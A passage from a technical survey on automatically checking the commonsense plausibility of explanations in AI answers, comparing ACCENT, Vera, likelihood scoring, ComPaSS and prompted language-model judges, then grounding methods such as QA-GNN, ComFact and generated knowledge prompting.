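A missed claim is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing appears in the output. If the extraction model overlooked the claim about comfort, Maya's answer would average 0.78 with a minimum of 0.74, so it would pass under either rule. A sentence with no triple may contain a missed claim, so the checker should list it as unchecked. The checker should also report "no verdict" where ACCENT gives 0.5, because that score makes an unchecked answer look mediocre and ranks it above answers with a known fault.

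Swapped roles are easier to see. In one DECO conversation, parents are raising money for their sick daughter's treatment, and the reply says they have the money and she is going tomorrow. The extraction model produced a triple in which PersonX both raises the money and goes for treatment, as if the parents were ill. It made the same mistake under four relations, although it also produced a correct version under oEffect.

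In Maya's case, the equivalent mistake would be a triple in which the friend who read the diary felt humiliated. COMET probably wouldn't generate humiliation as the friend's reaction, so a sound claim would get a low score. A simple test is to put the names back into the triple and compare the result with the answer. This also catches lost negations. In another conversation, a speaker admitted to not liking cleaning, but the model extracted "PersonX like cleaning".

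A sound claim can also score low because none of COMET's ten candidates covers it. COMET's tails tend to be generic, so a specific motive, such as revenge on someone who told a secret, may have no match. A low score suggests this problem when the candidates are reasonable but don't rule the claim out. Asking for more candidates may help, but the score is a maximum, so a single implausible candidate that matches a bad claim is enough to approve it.

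Different wording can have the same effect as a missing candidate. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) compared events from claims with events from evidence. In one pair, a sumo wrestler's career was "ending" in the claim, and he had to "retire" in the evidence. The two words alone had a similarity of 0.24, but adding the sentences around them raised it to 0.67. A checker could likewise add the event to both tails before comparing them, but shared words make any two phrases look more alike, including phrases that disagree.

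The last failure is that opposites can have similar embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that common similarity measures mainly reflect topic and can miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The effect is strongest in long texts, where adding "not" leaves most of the wording unchanged. Short tails are also at risk, since "to comfort PersonY" and "to upset PersonY" are both about someone's feelings.

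When this failure occurs, the closest candidate scores high but contradicts the claim, so anyone who reads the candidate will notice. Rebboud and colleagues automated this check by also classifying each text as positive or negative in tone. Their program treats similar texts with different tones as opposites. It classified the tone correctly for 80% of the triples, but the trial had only five claim-evidence pairs.

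A tone check would probably distinguish comforting someone from upsetting them. It would be less useful for distinguishing "to keep the diary private" from "to make the diary public", which need not differ in tone. Another option is to use embeddings trained to separate contradictions, but when Ghazarian and colleagues tried one such model, the correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 on DECO and from 0.22 to 0.26 on ConTurE.

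### Later methods based on the same steps

Several later projects kept the idea of extracting triples and comparing them with COMET's tails. *BOOST* (2023), for instance, uses it to steer a model's writing. It extracts the triples with a large language model and uses four ConceptNet-style relations.

*Robust Misinformation Detection by Visiting Potential Commonsense Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to news and social media posts. Its method, MD-PCC, adds six ConceptNet relations, such as MadeOf and UsedFor, to ACCENT's 12 so that it can also check claims about objects. It computes a conflict score for each triple from COMET's word probabilities and keeps only the triple with the highest score, which is the same idea as taking the minimum compatibility.

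MD-PCC then adds a sentence about that triple to the article and passes both to an existing misinformation detector. For a post claiming that meat floss is made of cotton, the added sentence was "However, meat floss is made of meatloaf instead of cotton." This is right about the cotton but wrong about the meatloaf, since meat floss is dried, shredded meat. A checker can use COMET's candidates as a reason to doubt a claim, but should not present them as corrections.

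The added sentence improved the detectors' results by an average of about 1 to 3 points on four existing datasets. On a new dataset in which every fake post conflicts with common sense, the gains were 2.3 to 2.6 points. The gains are modest, though the detectors were already fairly accurate on some of the datasets.

The gain again depended on the quality of extraction. MD-PCC raised one detector's F1 score on posts from the Chinese site Weibo from 76.4 to 78.3. When Wang and colleagues removed the worked examples from the extraction prompts and left the rest of the method unchanged, the score fell back to 76.4. Bad triples had cancelled almost the entire gain.

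Rebboud and colleagues trained a classifier on ATOMIC triples and machine-written ones to decide whether one event causes, enables, prevents or is meant to bring about another. Fixed rules then compare the events in a claim with those in a piece of evidence. For example, the rules reject the claim that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue if the evidence is that daily exercise prevents it.

This makes the reasoning visible, but the results were poor. The version with the ATOMIC classifier had an F1 score of 0.48 out of 1 on 86 pairs of claims and evidence chosen to suit the rules. Rebboud and colleagues found that the extraction model often shortened events so much that later comparisons were unreliable.

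A current general model would probably extract triples much better than T5-base. It could also resolve pronouns and use details from the question. Ghazarian and colleagues' result with human-extracted triples gives a rough idea of what better extraction would achieve if the rest of ACCENT stayed the same.

### Using the method on long answers

Ghazarian and colleagues tested ACCENT on short dialogue turns. The replies in DECO averaged 17.6 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the conversation before them had at most four turns. Answers that explain a family conflict or give job advice may be 20 times as long, so the reported correlations may not hold for such answers.

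Running ACCENT on such an answer in one piece would work badly. Its limit of one triple per relation would leave most claims unchecked, and an event might be several paragraphs away from the feeling it caused. It is better to run the procedure on one claim at a time:

1. Split the answer into single claims, and drop headings, filler and questions.
2. Replace pronouns with names, and add the event from the question that the claim depends on. "She felt humiliated" becomes "Maya felt humiliated after her friend read her diary aloud".
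3. Extract the triples for each claim, then put the names back to check them against the text.
4. Query COMET, and store the closest candidate with each score.
5. Report unchecked claims separately from low-scoring ones.

*Project Kaleidoscope* handles the first of these steps by removing fragments with simple filters, then using a language model to select the claims worth checking. The model receives each claim with the surrounding text, since a sentence like "That would make anyone leave" means little alone. Splitting sentences into single claims is also worthwhile. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, scores built from single claims tracked overall factuality noticeably better than scores built from whole sentences.

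The claims in a long answer also differ in importance. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), the researchers took a correct response to the question of which tribe Geronimo led and changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in its opening answer, leaving the rest alone. Averaging the claim scores can hide this mistake because the minor claims are all still correct. Using the lowest score would catch it if the checker scored that claim correctly, but would treat an error in a passing remark as equally serious.

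A checker can deal with this by marking the claims that answer the question and reporting their lowest score separately. In Maya's case, those claims are that she felt humiliated and that she wanted to get away, and their lowest score is 0.74. The friend's motive is an extra claim with a score of 0.21. The checker can then report that the explanation for her leaving is plausible and that the remark about comfort is doubtful. This works less well for open-ended questions, such as how Maya and her friend might make up, because it is often unclear which claims matter most.

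## Plausibility models and language-model judges as the checker

ACCENT loses much of its accuracy when it turns an answer into triples. A checker can skip that step and score the sentence directly, either with a plausibility model trained on statements labelled true or false, or by prompting a general language model to judge it. Both are easier to set up than ACCENT, but neither can show the reader a human-written entry from a knowledge graph.

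### How Vera learned to score statements

Vera scores the plausibility of one declarative sentence from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the border between implausible and plausible. In *VERA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the model from the roughly 5-billion-parameter encoder of the language model T5. Vera relies only on what it learned in training.

The first training stage used about 1.6 million entries from ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB, a collection of general statements. A program turned each entry into a sentence and labelled it true. It then made three false versions of each sentence by swapping in random subjects from the same source, which gave about 6 million statements.

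For example, the compliment entry from ATOMIC might become "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment because PersonX wanted to be nice". Replacing the event could give "PersonX misses the bus because PersonX wanted to be nice", which is a good false statement. But it could also give "PersonX holds the door because PersonX wanted to be nice", which is sensible and would still get the label "false". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong in this way and that the false statements are fairly easy to spot.

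The second stage used about 400,000 statements from 19 sets of common-sense questions. Each statement combines a question with an answer and is true only if the answer is correct. For nine of the sets, the researchers added more false statements by generating 50 answers with a small language model and keeping the three to which it assigned the lowest probability. Training on the large, noisy collection first and then on the smaller, cleaner one worked better than using either alone or mixing them.

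Training tries to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

> total loss = binary loss + multiple-choice loss + 0.1 × contrastive loss

- The binary loss looks at one statement at a time. For a score s, it is −log s if the statement is true and −log(1 − s) if it is false.
- The multiple-choice loss compares all the statements made from the same question or entry. It is small when the true one scores far above the others.
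- The contrastive loss works on the model's internal representations. It draws statements with the same label together and pushes those with opposite labels apart.

The last two matter because a good explanation and a bad one can be nearly identical. For example, "She read the diary aloud to tease her friend" and "She read the diary aloud to comfort her friend" differ by one word.

In early experiments, Vera's scores were too close to 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues corrected this with temperature calibration, which divides the model's raw output z by a fixed number T before converting it to a score:

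> s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T were 2, for example, a raw output of 3 would give a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The researchers chose the T that brought the scores closest to the actual share of true statements on a set of validation questions. Calibration doesn't change the order of the statements or move any of them across the 0.5 threshold. After calibration, the average gap between the score and the actual share was at most 3 percentage points on the benchmarks.

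A Vera score therefore has a clearer meaning than an ACCENT score. Roughly 70% of the statements that score about 0.7 should be correct, at least if they resemble the benchmark statements. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people would act as the statement describes, because the training labels were only "true" and "false".

### How well Vera works

Liu and colleagues tested Vera on three groups of benchmarks. The "seen" group contained new questions from datasets that had contributed to the training data. The other two groups came from datasets not used in training, and the third contained less familiar kinds of task.

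| Model | Seen | Unseen, similar tasks | Unseen, less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

On Social IQA, a seen benchmark about people in everyday situations, Vera chose the right answer from three options 80.1% of the time. Social IQA is the benchmark closest to the claims about Maya.

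Vera's win over GPT-4 is outdated, since the GPT-4 in the table dates from 2023 and is several generations old. The test format also partly explains the win. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Vera could pick the statement with the highest score. GPT-4 gave only "yes" or "no" for each statement, so if it accepted two, the tie was broken at random. Liu and colleagues warn that this may underestimate GPT-4.

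Yes-or-no benchmarks avoid the problem, and they are closer to a checker's task because each statement stands alone. GPT-4 was ahead on all four:

| Benchmark | Vera | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 68.6% | 81.0% |
| Spatial Commonsense | 93.4% | 100% |
| StrategyQA | 65.1% | 70.0% |
| CREAK | 85.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4's results are all whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers ran it on only about 100 statements per benchmark. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the gap on CommonsenseQA 2.0 is probably too large. So a general model may already have been the better judge of a single claim in 2023.

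Vera's accuracy fell on both seen and unseen benchmarks when Liu and colleagues left out the first training stage, which used ATOMIC 2020 and GenericsKB. Training on ATOMIC 2020 can therefore help a checker that never queries the graph, although the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of GenericsKB.

Vera was also useful as a filter, as the critic was for ATOMIC-10x. Background statements written by GPT-3 raised a smaller question-answering model's accuracy from 60.45% to 67.44%, a gain of 6.99 points. When the researchers kept only statements that Vera scored above 0.5, the gain grew to 10.22 points, evidently because some of the discarded statements had been leading the smaller model to wrong answers.

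The test closest to checking real answers was much smaller. Liu and colleagues collected 27 common-sense errors by ChatGPT that people had reported online, and wrote a corrected version of each. On these 54 statements, Vera detected errors with 91% precision and 74% recall. These figures are consistent with Vera catching 20 of the 27 errors and wrongly flagging 2 of the corrected statements.

Vera gave a plausibility score of 0.04 to the claim that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense, and 0.96 to the corrected claim that it would float. But it gave 0.80 to the claim that one can draw a diagonal line in a triangle, even though triangles have no diagonals.

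There are two reasons not to expect the same precision elsewhere. Half of the statements were wrong, whereas errors in ordinary answers are usually rarer. And the published examples are about numbers, shapes and physics, not motives or feelings.

### What Vera cannot judge well

Vera is designed for single sentences that make sense without further context. It was not trained on long or complicated statements, and its developers leave to future work any conclusions that depend on extra details. Claims taken from an answer must therefore be rewritten, as they are for ACCENT, before Vera can score them.

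Liu and colleagues also report that Vera is not very robust to negation or paraphrase. The two false alarms fit this, because both were true statements that something is impossible. Vera scored "It is impossible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle" at 0.28, and a statement that a lunar eclipse cannot follow a solar eclipse by one day at 0.48.

A practical precaution is to score each claim in two or three wordings, along with its opposite. If the wordings get very different scores, or the claim and its opposite both score high, the checker should report "no verdict". Vera has no built-in warning of this kind and returns a score for every input, including encyclopedic facts and moral claims, which its training was not meant to cover.

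### Likelihood: does the sentence look probable?

Any language model that reveals its word probabilities can score a sentence without special training. The usual measure is the average log probability of the words:

> score = (1 / n) × Σ log P(word | earlier words)

Here n is the number of words, and dividing by it keeps long sentences from scoring low just for being long. The assumption is that sensible sentences resemble the model's training text more than silly ones do.

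*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that the likelihood a language model assigns to a text is a more reliable measure of plausibility than the model's answers to simple prompts without examples. This was true of both base and instruction-tuned models. The prompted answers were inconsistent and often poor.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities a checker needs to compute likelihood. Likelihood also depends on both wording and plausibility, so a sensible claim in unusual words can score below a silly one in common words. It is safest for comparing claims that differ in only a few words, such as several motives for the same act.

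Karakaş (2026) found in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* that even such close comparisons can fail. The study used Turkish sentences with two possible readings, such as one about the bodyguard of a model "who ran away from reporters". Grammatically, either person could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. In other sentences, everyday knowledge favoured the other reading.

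The 86 Turkish speakers chose the first person in 65.2% of cases when plausibility favoured that reading and in 26.3% when it favoured the other, a shift of 38.9 points. Karakaş then compared the likelihoods that three language models gave each reading. A Turkish version of GPT-2 didn't shift at all, a small DeepSeek model shifted by 10 points, and Qwen3-30B shifted by 20 points in the wrong direction.

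The last figure is weak evidence of a reversal because it reflects a difference of only two sentences out of 20. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and Karakaş never asked them a question, so the study's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is much broader than its evidence. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a small model's likelihoods to decide who did what.

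### ComPaSS: how much does the added detail change the meaning?

ComPaSS, introduced in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also uses an existing model without further training, but it measures changes in meaning instead of probability. It is based on the observation that people leave obvious details unsaid, so adding one should change a sentence's meaning very little.

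The method has three steps:

1. Write an "anchor" sentence without the detail, such as "There is a penguin", and a "candidate" sentence with it, such as "There is a black penguin".
2. Convert both into embeddings, as ACCENT does with tails.
3. Use the similarity of the two embeddings as the plausibility score.

"There is a green penguin" should be further from the anchor than "There is a black penguin". For open questions, GPT-4 rewrites the question and each answer as a statement, and the anchor has a blank where the answer would go.

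Cui and colleagues compared several checkers on 55 open questions, each with several possible answers and human preference scores for them. One asks where farmers with newly harvested crops are, and people prefer "farm" to "truck". The checkers had to rank the answers as people did:

| Checker | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| ComPaSS with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | 0.49 |
| Likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | 0.48 |
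| Vera | 0.46 |
| ACCENT | 0.35 |

The top three are too close to rank with only 55 questions. ACCENT's gap is larger, but the test didn't suit it. None of ACCENT's 12 relations describes where something is, so it can't properly represent an answer such as "farm".

Vera's result is more surprising, because it was trained on 7 million statements and did no better than plain likelihood from a general model. Vera learned to separate true statements from false ones, while this test measures how well a model picks the answer people prefer from several acceptable ones. Vera's training may still help a checker that mainly needs to catch bad claims.

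Cui and colleagues also report that ComPaSS matched or beat GPT-4 at choosing the more plausible of two colours, shapes or materials for an object. The best version, which used a model trained on images as well as text, scored 94.3% on shapes, against 89.2% for GPT-4, and the two tied at 93.3% on one of the colour tests. These results don't cover the open questions, motives or feelings, and the GPT-4 version dates from early 2024.

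The researchers illustrate the advantage with sheep. Because "black sheep" is an idiom, black sheep appear in text far more often than their numbers would suggest, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overestimated how common they are. ComPaSS gave a more realistic ranking. Images help because a photograph shows a sheep's colour even if nobody thought to mention it. They would probably help less in judging a friend's reasons for reading a diary.

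ComPaSS can rank answers, but it can't determine whether an answer is good enough. Cui and colleagues found no fixed similarity threshold that separates plausible from implausible claims. In Maya's case, a checker could rank comfort below other motives, such as getting a laugh or revenge, but the similarity score alone wouldn't show that comfort is implausible.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

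A prompted judge is a general language model that receives a claim and instructions for rating it. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a yes-or-no answer on whether a statement was correct "based on commonsense knowledge". Later studies use graded scales and more detailed instructions.

Language-model judges are very good at spotting nonsense. *Zero-Shot Commonsense Validation and Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Alfugaha and AL-Smadi, 2025) tested them on 1,000 pairs of statements, such as one about putting a turkey into the fridge and one about putting an elephant into it. LLaMA3-70B picked the absurd statement 98.4% of the time, close to the human score of 99.1%. The best earlier system trained for the task had reached 97.0%.

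The same model did less well when it had to choose, from three options, the reason a statement was wrong. It scored 93.4%, compared with 97.8% for people and 95.0% for the best trained system, which drew on ConceptNet. Some of the model's mistakes are debatable. For the statement "There are four years each season", it chose "A season is shorter than a year", while the official answer was "A year can be divided into four seasons".

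The claims that need checking tend to be less obvious than whether an elephant fits in a fridge, and people disagree about them more. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, therefore used people's opinions as the standard. They had 2,046 people judge samples from 4,407 statements, which ranged from plain facts to sayings like "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For each statement, people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would.

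The researchers gave 35 language models the same two questions and scored each model, like each person, on how often its answers matched the majority. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people. Many of the models are now old, and disagreeing with the majority about a saying is hardly an error. Two of the details still matter for checking:

- Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even where people were divided. A judge's stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of how plausible a claim is.
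- Almost all models did better on statements about the physical world than on statements about social life, which is where most claims about motives and feelings belong.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared how strongly models and people agreed on each statement. The best single model's scores correlated at 0.43 with people's, while those of two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other. A weighted combination of all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, about twice as much as the best single model. Combining several different judges may therefore work better than using one, although the researchers needed human ratings to set the weights.

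### Newer judges and borderline claims

The strongest recent result comes from *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina, in order from clearly plausible to clearly implausible.

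Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics rated 120 such sentences on a four-level scale. Pairs of students agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.529, which is on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. GPT-5.1 agreed with individual students at an average of 0.530, so on this task it could replace one of the raters without measurably reducing agreement.

However, only two of the six models passed the researchers' test for replacing a rater: GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy was also very uneven across the scale. The best judge was right only 57% of the time on the "somewhat implausible" sentences, such as the one with the hockey player, and the students also disagreed most about these.

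The claim that Maya's friend meant to comfort her is similarly borderline, since it is odd but not absurd. A judge's verdict on it deserves less trust than a verdict on an obviously good or bad claim. Most sentences in *STRIVE* are also about which occupations suit an action, so good performance on them may not carry over to motives.

*STRIVE* told its judge to make the strongest case for rating each sentence one level higher and one level lower, and to accept the original rating only if both cases were clearly weaker. This part of the instructions is worth copying. For the claim about comfort, it would make the judge consider what might make reading a diary aloud a kind act.

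Prompted judges can also take a whole situation into account. A 2026 competition asked systems to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a particular meaning of an ambiguous word is in a five-sentence story. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings and outperformed models trained for the task and methods based on embeddings. The prompt told GPT-4o to assess the beginning of the story, the sentence with the word, and the ending separately before combining the assessments.

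*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), the tenth-place entry, also came close to human ratings by showing language models suitable examples. But it did worse on ambiguous stories, much as *STRIVE*'s judges did on borderline sentences.

### Arguments can change the verdict

Answers often include arguments for their own claims. For example, an answer might follow its claim about comfort with the argument that hearing the diary read with affection would show Maya how much people cared. A judge given this argument may rate the claim higher, even though nothing in the question supports it.

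In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They took 100 questions from two common-sense benchmarks and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People and 17 language models rated the answers from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), with and without the arguments.

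The table shows how the average rating changed on Social IQA, the benchmark about social situations:

| Raters | Wrong answer, argument for it | Correct answer, argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.47 | −1.39 |
| OpenAI models | +0.88 | −1.70 |
| Other models | +0.82 | −1.09 |

An argument for a wrong answer changed the models' judgments almost twice as much as people's. The arguments described only possible circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, and gave no new evidence about the situation.

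OpenAI's models also reacted more strongly than the others to arguments against an answer. Palta and colleagues suggest that these models favour arguments written by GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI's models differ from the others in many other ways, and the gap between the two groups was much smaller for arguments in favour of an answer.

A checker should therefore give the judge the question and the claim, but not the answer's supporting argument. A human reviewer should rate the claim before reading the judge's reasons, since people's ratings shifted as well.

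Including an argument on each side is at best a partial fix. It lowered the ratings of correct answers and, for the models, slightly raised the ratings of wrong ones, which made correct and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

### When the judge has already helped with the answer

*STRIVE* also shows that when a model gives feedback on a text and then grades the revision, its grades can improve even when another model's do not. GPT-5.1 wrote sets of sentences for 60 verbs, then revised them to correct faults that GPT-5.1 had pointed out as the judge. The share of sets that passed every check rose from 28.3% to 75.0% with GPT-5.1 as the judge, but fell from 51.7% to 41.7% with Qwen3-30B.

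GPT-5.1 may still have been right. Qwen3-30B agreed less well with people in the rating test, and the checks also covered whether readers could picture the people as visually distinct. But an increase that appears in only one judge's scores may reflect that judge's preferences. If a system revises its answers until a judge accepts them, a different judge should do the final check.

Vera and ACCENT are more independent of current systems because they use older models and learned partly from human-written entries, though some circularity remains.

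### Which checker to use

| | Graph comparison, as in ACCENT | Trained model, as in Vera | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest of the three on current evidence | Good on short, clear statements | Best models match a human rater on simple events, but are weak on borderline ones |
| Explanation | The triple and COMET's closest candidate | A score only | Written reasons, which can persuade even when they are wrong |
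| Cost | Low per claim, but the most work to set up | Low, since one 5-billion-parameter model runs on the user's own hardware | A call to a large model for each claim, and more for long reasoning |
| Independence from the answering model | Fairly high | Fairly high | Low if the same or a related model wrote the answer |

The accuracy row combines results from different tests, because none of these studies ran ACCENT, Vera and a current general model on the same claims. Plain lookup in ATOMIC would be the most independent option and the easiest to explain, but it finds a match too rarely to serve as the main check.

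Baghel and colleagues left the GPT-5.1 judge out of part of their results because of their budget, so cost can matter even for researchers. But prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so cost is mainly a concern for someone with millions of claims to check. They could score every claim with Vera and send only those with low or middling scores to a stronger judge, though this risks missing bad claims that Vera scores high.

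For a smaller number of answers, the best first judge is a strong current model from a different developer than the answering system. The graph is most useful after the judge flags a claim. If the judge rates the friend's wish to comfort Maya as somewhat implausible, the checker can look up what people wrote about similar acts in ATOMIC and show those entries next to the verdict. If the entries support the claim, a person should decide whether the claim is plausible.

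## Giving the graph's knowledge to a model before it answers

A checker finds a bad explanation only after a model has written it. Someone who also controls the answering system can try to prevent the mistake by giving the model relevant common-sense knowledge first. This is grounding, and it has four main forms:

- Retrieve triples from a graph, turn them into sentences and add them to the prompt.
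- Retrieve a connected part of the graph, called a subgraph, and have a neural network process it alongside the text.
- Have a language model write relevant statements, then add them to the question.
- Adjust the model's choice of words while it writes, using a score based on the graph.

### Retrieving part of a graph

Adding triples to a prompt works with any model. Processing a subgraph requires training, but it keeps the links between triples.

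*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is an early subgraph system for multiple-choice questions. It matches words in the question and in each answer option to ConceptNet entries, finds paths of up to three links between them, and learns which paths to weight most. On CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,102 everyday questions with five options each, KagNet raised the accuracy of BERT-base, an early language model, from 53.3% to 56.2%. It raised the accuracy of the larger BERT-large by only 1.3 points.

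Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, added a test of relevance. Their system handles each answer option as follows:

1. It finds the ConceptNet entries mentioned in the question and the option.
2. It retrieves the entries that lie on paths of up to two links between them.
3. A language model estimates how likely each retrieved entry is, given the question and the option. The system keeps the 200 highest-scoring entries.
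4. It adds a node for the question and option together, and links this node to the entries they mention.
5. A neural network passes information along the links, so that the new node and the ConceptNet entries influence each other.
6. The system combines the result with the language model's own reading of the text to score the option. The option with the highest score wins.

The third step matters because the retrieved entries include off-topic ones, such as "river bank" in one of the researchers' examples, and generic ones, such as "place". A search that follows paths of up to three links returns more than 400 entries on average. On CommonsenseQA, QA-GNN scored 4.7 points higher than the same language model without a graph.

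Neither system can write an explanation, so to use one on the question about Maya, someone would have to supply the possible reasons for her leaving. *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) connects a graph network to a language model whose weights stay fixed, but the demonstration uses Wikidata and the answers are again entities.

### When a true triple has no bearing on the question

A search for Maya's question might match the word "party" and return the triple that people throw parties to celebrate, which is true but doesn't help explain why she left.

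Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ComFact*, measured how common such triples are. They took excerpts from dialogues and stories and searched ATOMIC 2020 for related triples, using both shared words and similar embeddings. Two crowd workers then judged whether each triple was relevant to the excerpt:

| Source of excerpts | Always relevant | Sometimes relevant | Workers disagreed | Irrelevant |
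|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat (dialogues) | 25% | 2% | 12% | 61% |
| MuTual (dialogues) | 33% | 6% | 24% | 37% |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 28% | 3% | 14% | 55% |
| Film summaries | 18% | 5% | 23% | 54% |

These figures leave out triples whose heads the workers had already rejected, so the original search results were even noisier. In one case, the phrase "good luck" retrieved a triple about good being used to destroy evil.

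Relevance can also depend on what the speaker says later. The fact that people write books to tell stories is relevant if the speaker goes on to talk about making up stories, but not if the speaker wants to publish scientific papers. An answering system often has to decide which facts are relevant without knowing these details.

Gao and colleagues trained language models to filter the triples. When it saw only the current and earlier text, the best model had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.77, compared with 0.34 to 0.45 for keeping every triple the search returned and 0.90 to 0.95 for people. They then used such a filter on COMET's inferences before passing them to a dialogue system. The system's BLEU-1 score rose from 13.3 to 15.1 out of 100, which is an encouraging but weak sign because BLEU-1 measures only word overlap.

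### Writing knowledge for the question

A language model can write statements for the question at hand, which avoids searching a graph. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave GPT-3 an instruction and five examples of questions with helpful statements. For most tests, it then wrote 20 statements for each new question. A second model, which the researchers call the inference model, answered the question once without a statement and once with each statement. The score of an answer a was its highest probability in any of these attempts:

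> score(a) = max P(a | statement m, question), for m = 0 to 20

Here m = 0 means the model received no statement. In one example, the inference model accepted the claim that golfers try to get a higher score than others. It changed its answer when given the statement that the player with the lowest score wins.

The gains depended on how well the inference model already handled the questions. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 47.3% for a model with no training on the task. For a model trained on the task, it went from 85.2% to 85.3%, and adding random sentences gave 85.4%. On a harder set of school science questions, the statements still raised a trained model's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.3%.

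Two experts also examined statements that had changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, up to 50 from each of two tests. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. The scoring rule makes harmful statements more dangerous because the final answer depends on whichever statement makes the model most confident, even if that statement is false. Filtering the statements first, as Liu and colleagues did with Vera, can reduce this risk.

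### Why selective use beats constant use

Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, tested whether a model should receive such statements every time. Their task was natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, if the premise describes a woman with a big grin and the hypothesis is that she has been shot, the decision requires the everyday knowledge that people who have been shot don't usually grin.

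The researchers took 2,000 pairs from SNLI, which uses short image captions, and 2,000 from ANLI, which has longer texts that people wrote to be difficult for models. They tested Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b in five steps:

1. The model named the type of common-sense knowledge that a pair required and wrote a one-sentence statement. It did this five times per pair.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated each statement's helpfulness from 1 to 10.
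3. In a separate session, the model labelled the pair with the statement in its prompt.
4. The model also labelled the pair without a statement, giving a short explanation.
5. For selective use, the researchers took the label from step 3 if the rating reached a threshold and the label from step 4 if it didn't. They chose thresholds of 8 or 9 using 500 pairs from each set and tested them on the other 1,500.

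The researchers needed a judge because everyday rules seldom have a reference text to compare with. They counted a statement as correct if the judge rated it 9 or 10. By this standard, 64% of gpt-oss-120b's statements were correct on SNLI and 57% on ANLI, compared with 44% and 38% for Llama. The researchers call this measure factuality, but they prompted the judge to rate how helpful a statement was. A true statement that was irrelevant to the pair would therefore count as wrong, so the figures probably overstate how many statements were false.

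The table shows the accuracy of the labels:

| Model and test | No statement | Statement every time | Selective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Adding a statement every time lowered accuracy in two of the four cases. The models chose "neutral" too often without a statement, and adding one made them more likely to choose a different answer. This helped when the correct answer was not "neutral". On SNLI, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on contradictions rose from 47.5% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 95.8% to 73.9%.

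In one example, the statement that someone resting above a metro entrance is probably near a metro station led to a correct inference. In another, a woman was helping a girl with an experiment, and the statement was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child. The model wrongly concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. A general statement about friends comforting each other could similarly lead a model to give Maya's friend a motive that the question doesn't support.

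Selective use gave the best results in all four cases, scoring 3.9 to 8.5 points higher than using no statement. However, the judge's prompt included the correct label. A judge given "neutral" as the correct label can give a low rating to any statement that points to another label, and the system then ignores that statement. Jayaweera and colleagues describe the experiment as an approximation of an oracle and acknowledge that such signals are usually unavailable in practice. The gains therefore better indicate what near-ideal selection could achieve. The prompts with and without a statement also differed in wording, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

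A practical version would ask a judge, without showing it the answer, whether a statement from the graph applies to the case. The developer should then confirm, on questions with known answers, that giving the model the selected statements works better than giving it none.

### Steering the model while it writes

*BOOST* changes the probabilities of the next word, so the model doesn't have to read any extra text. Its task is to write a sensible sentence containing given words, such as "ant", "eat" and "telephone". Training works like this:

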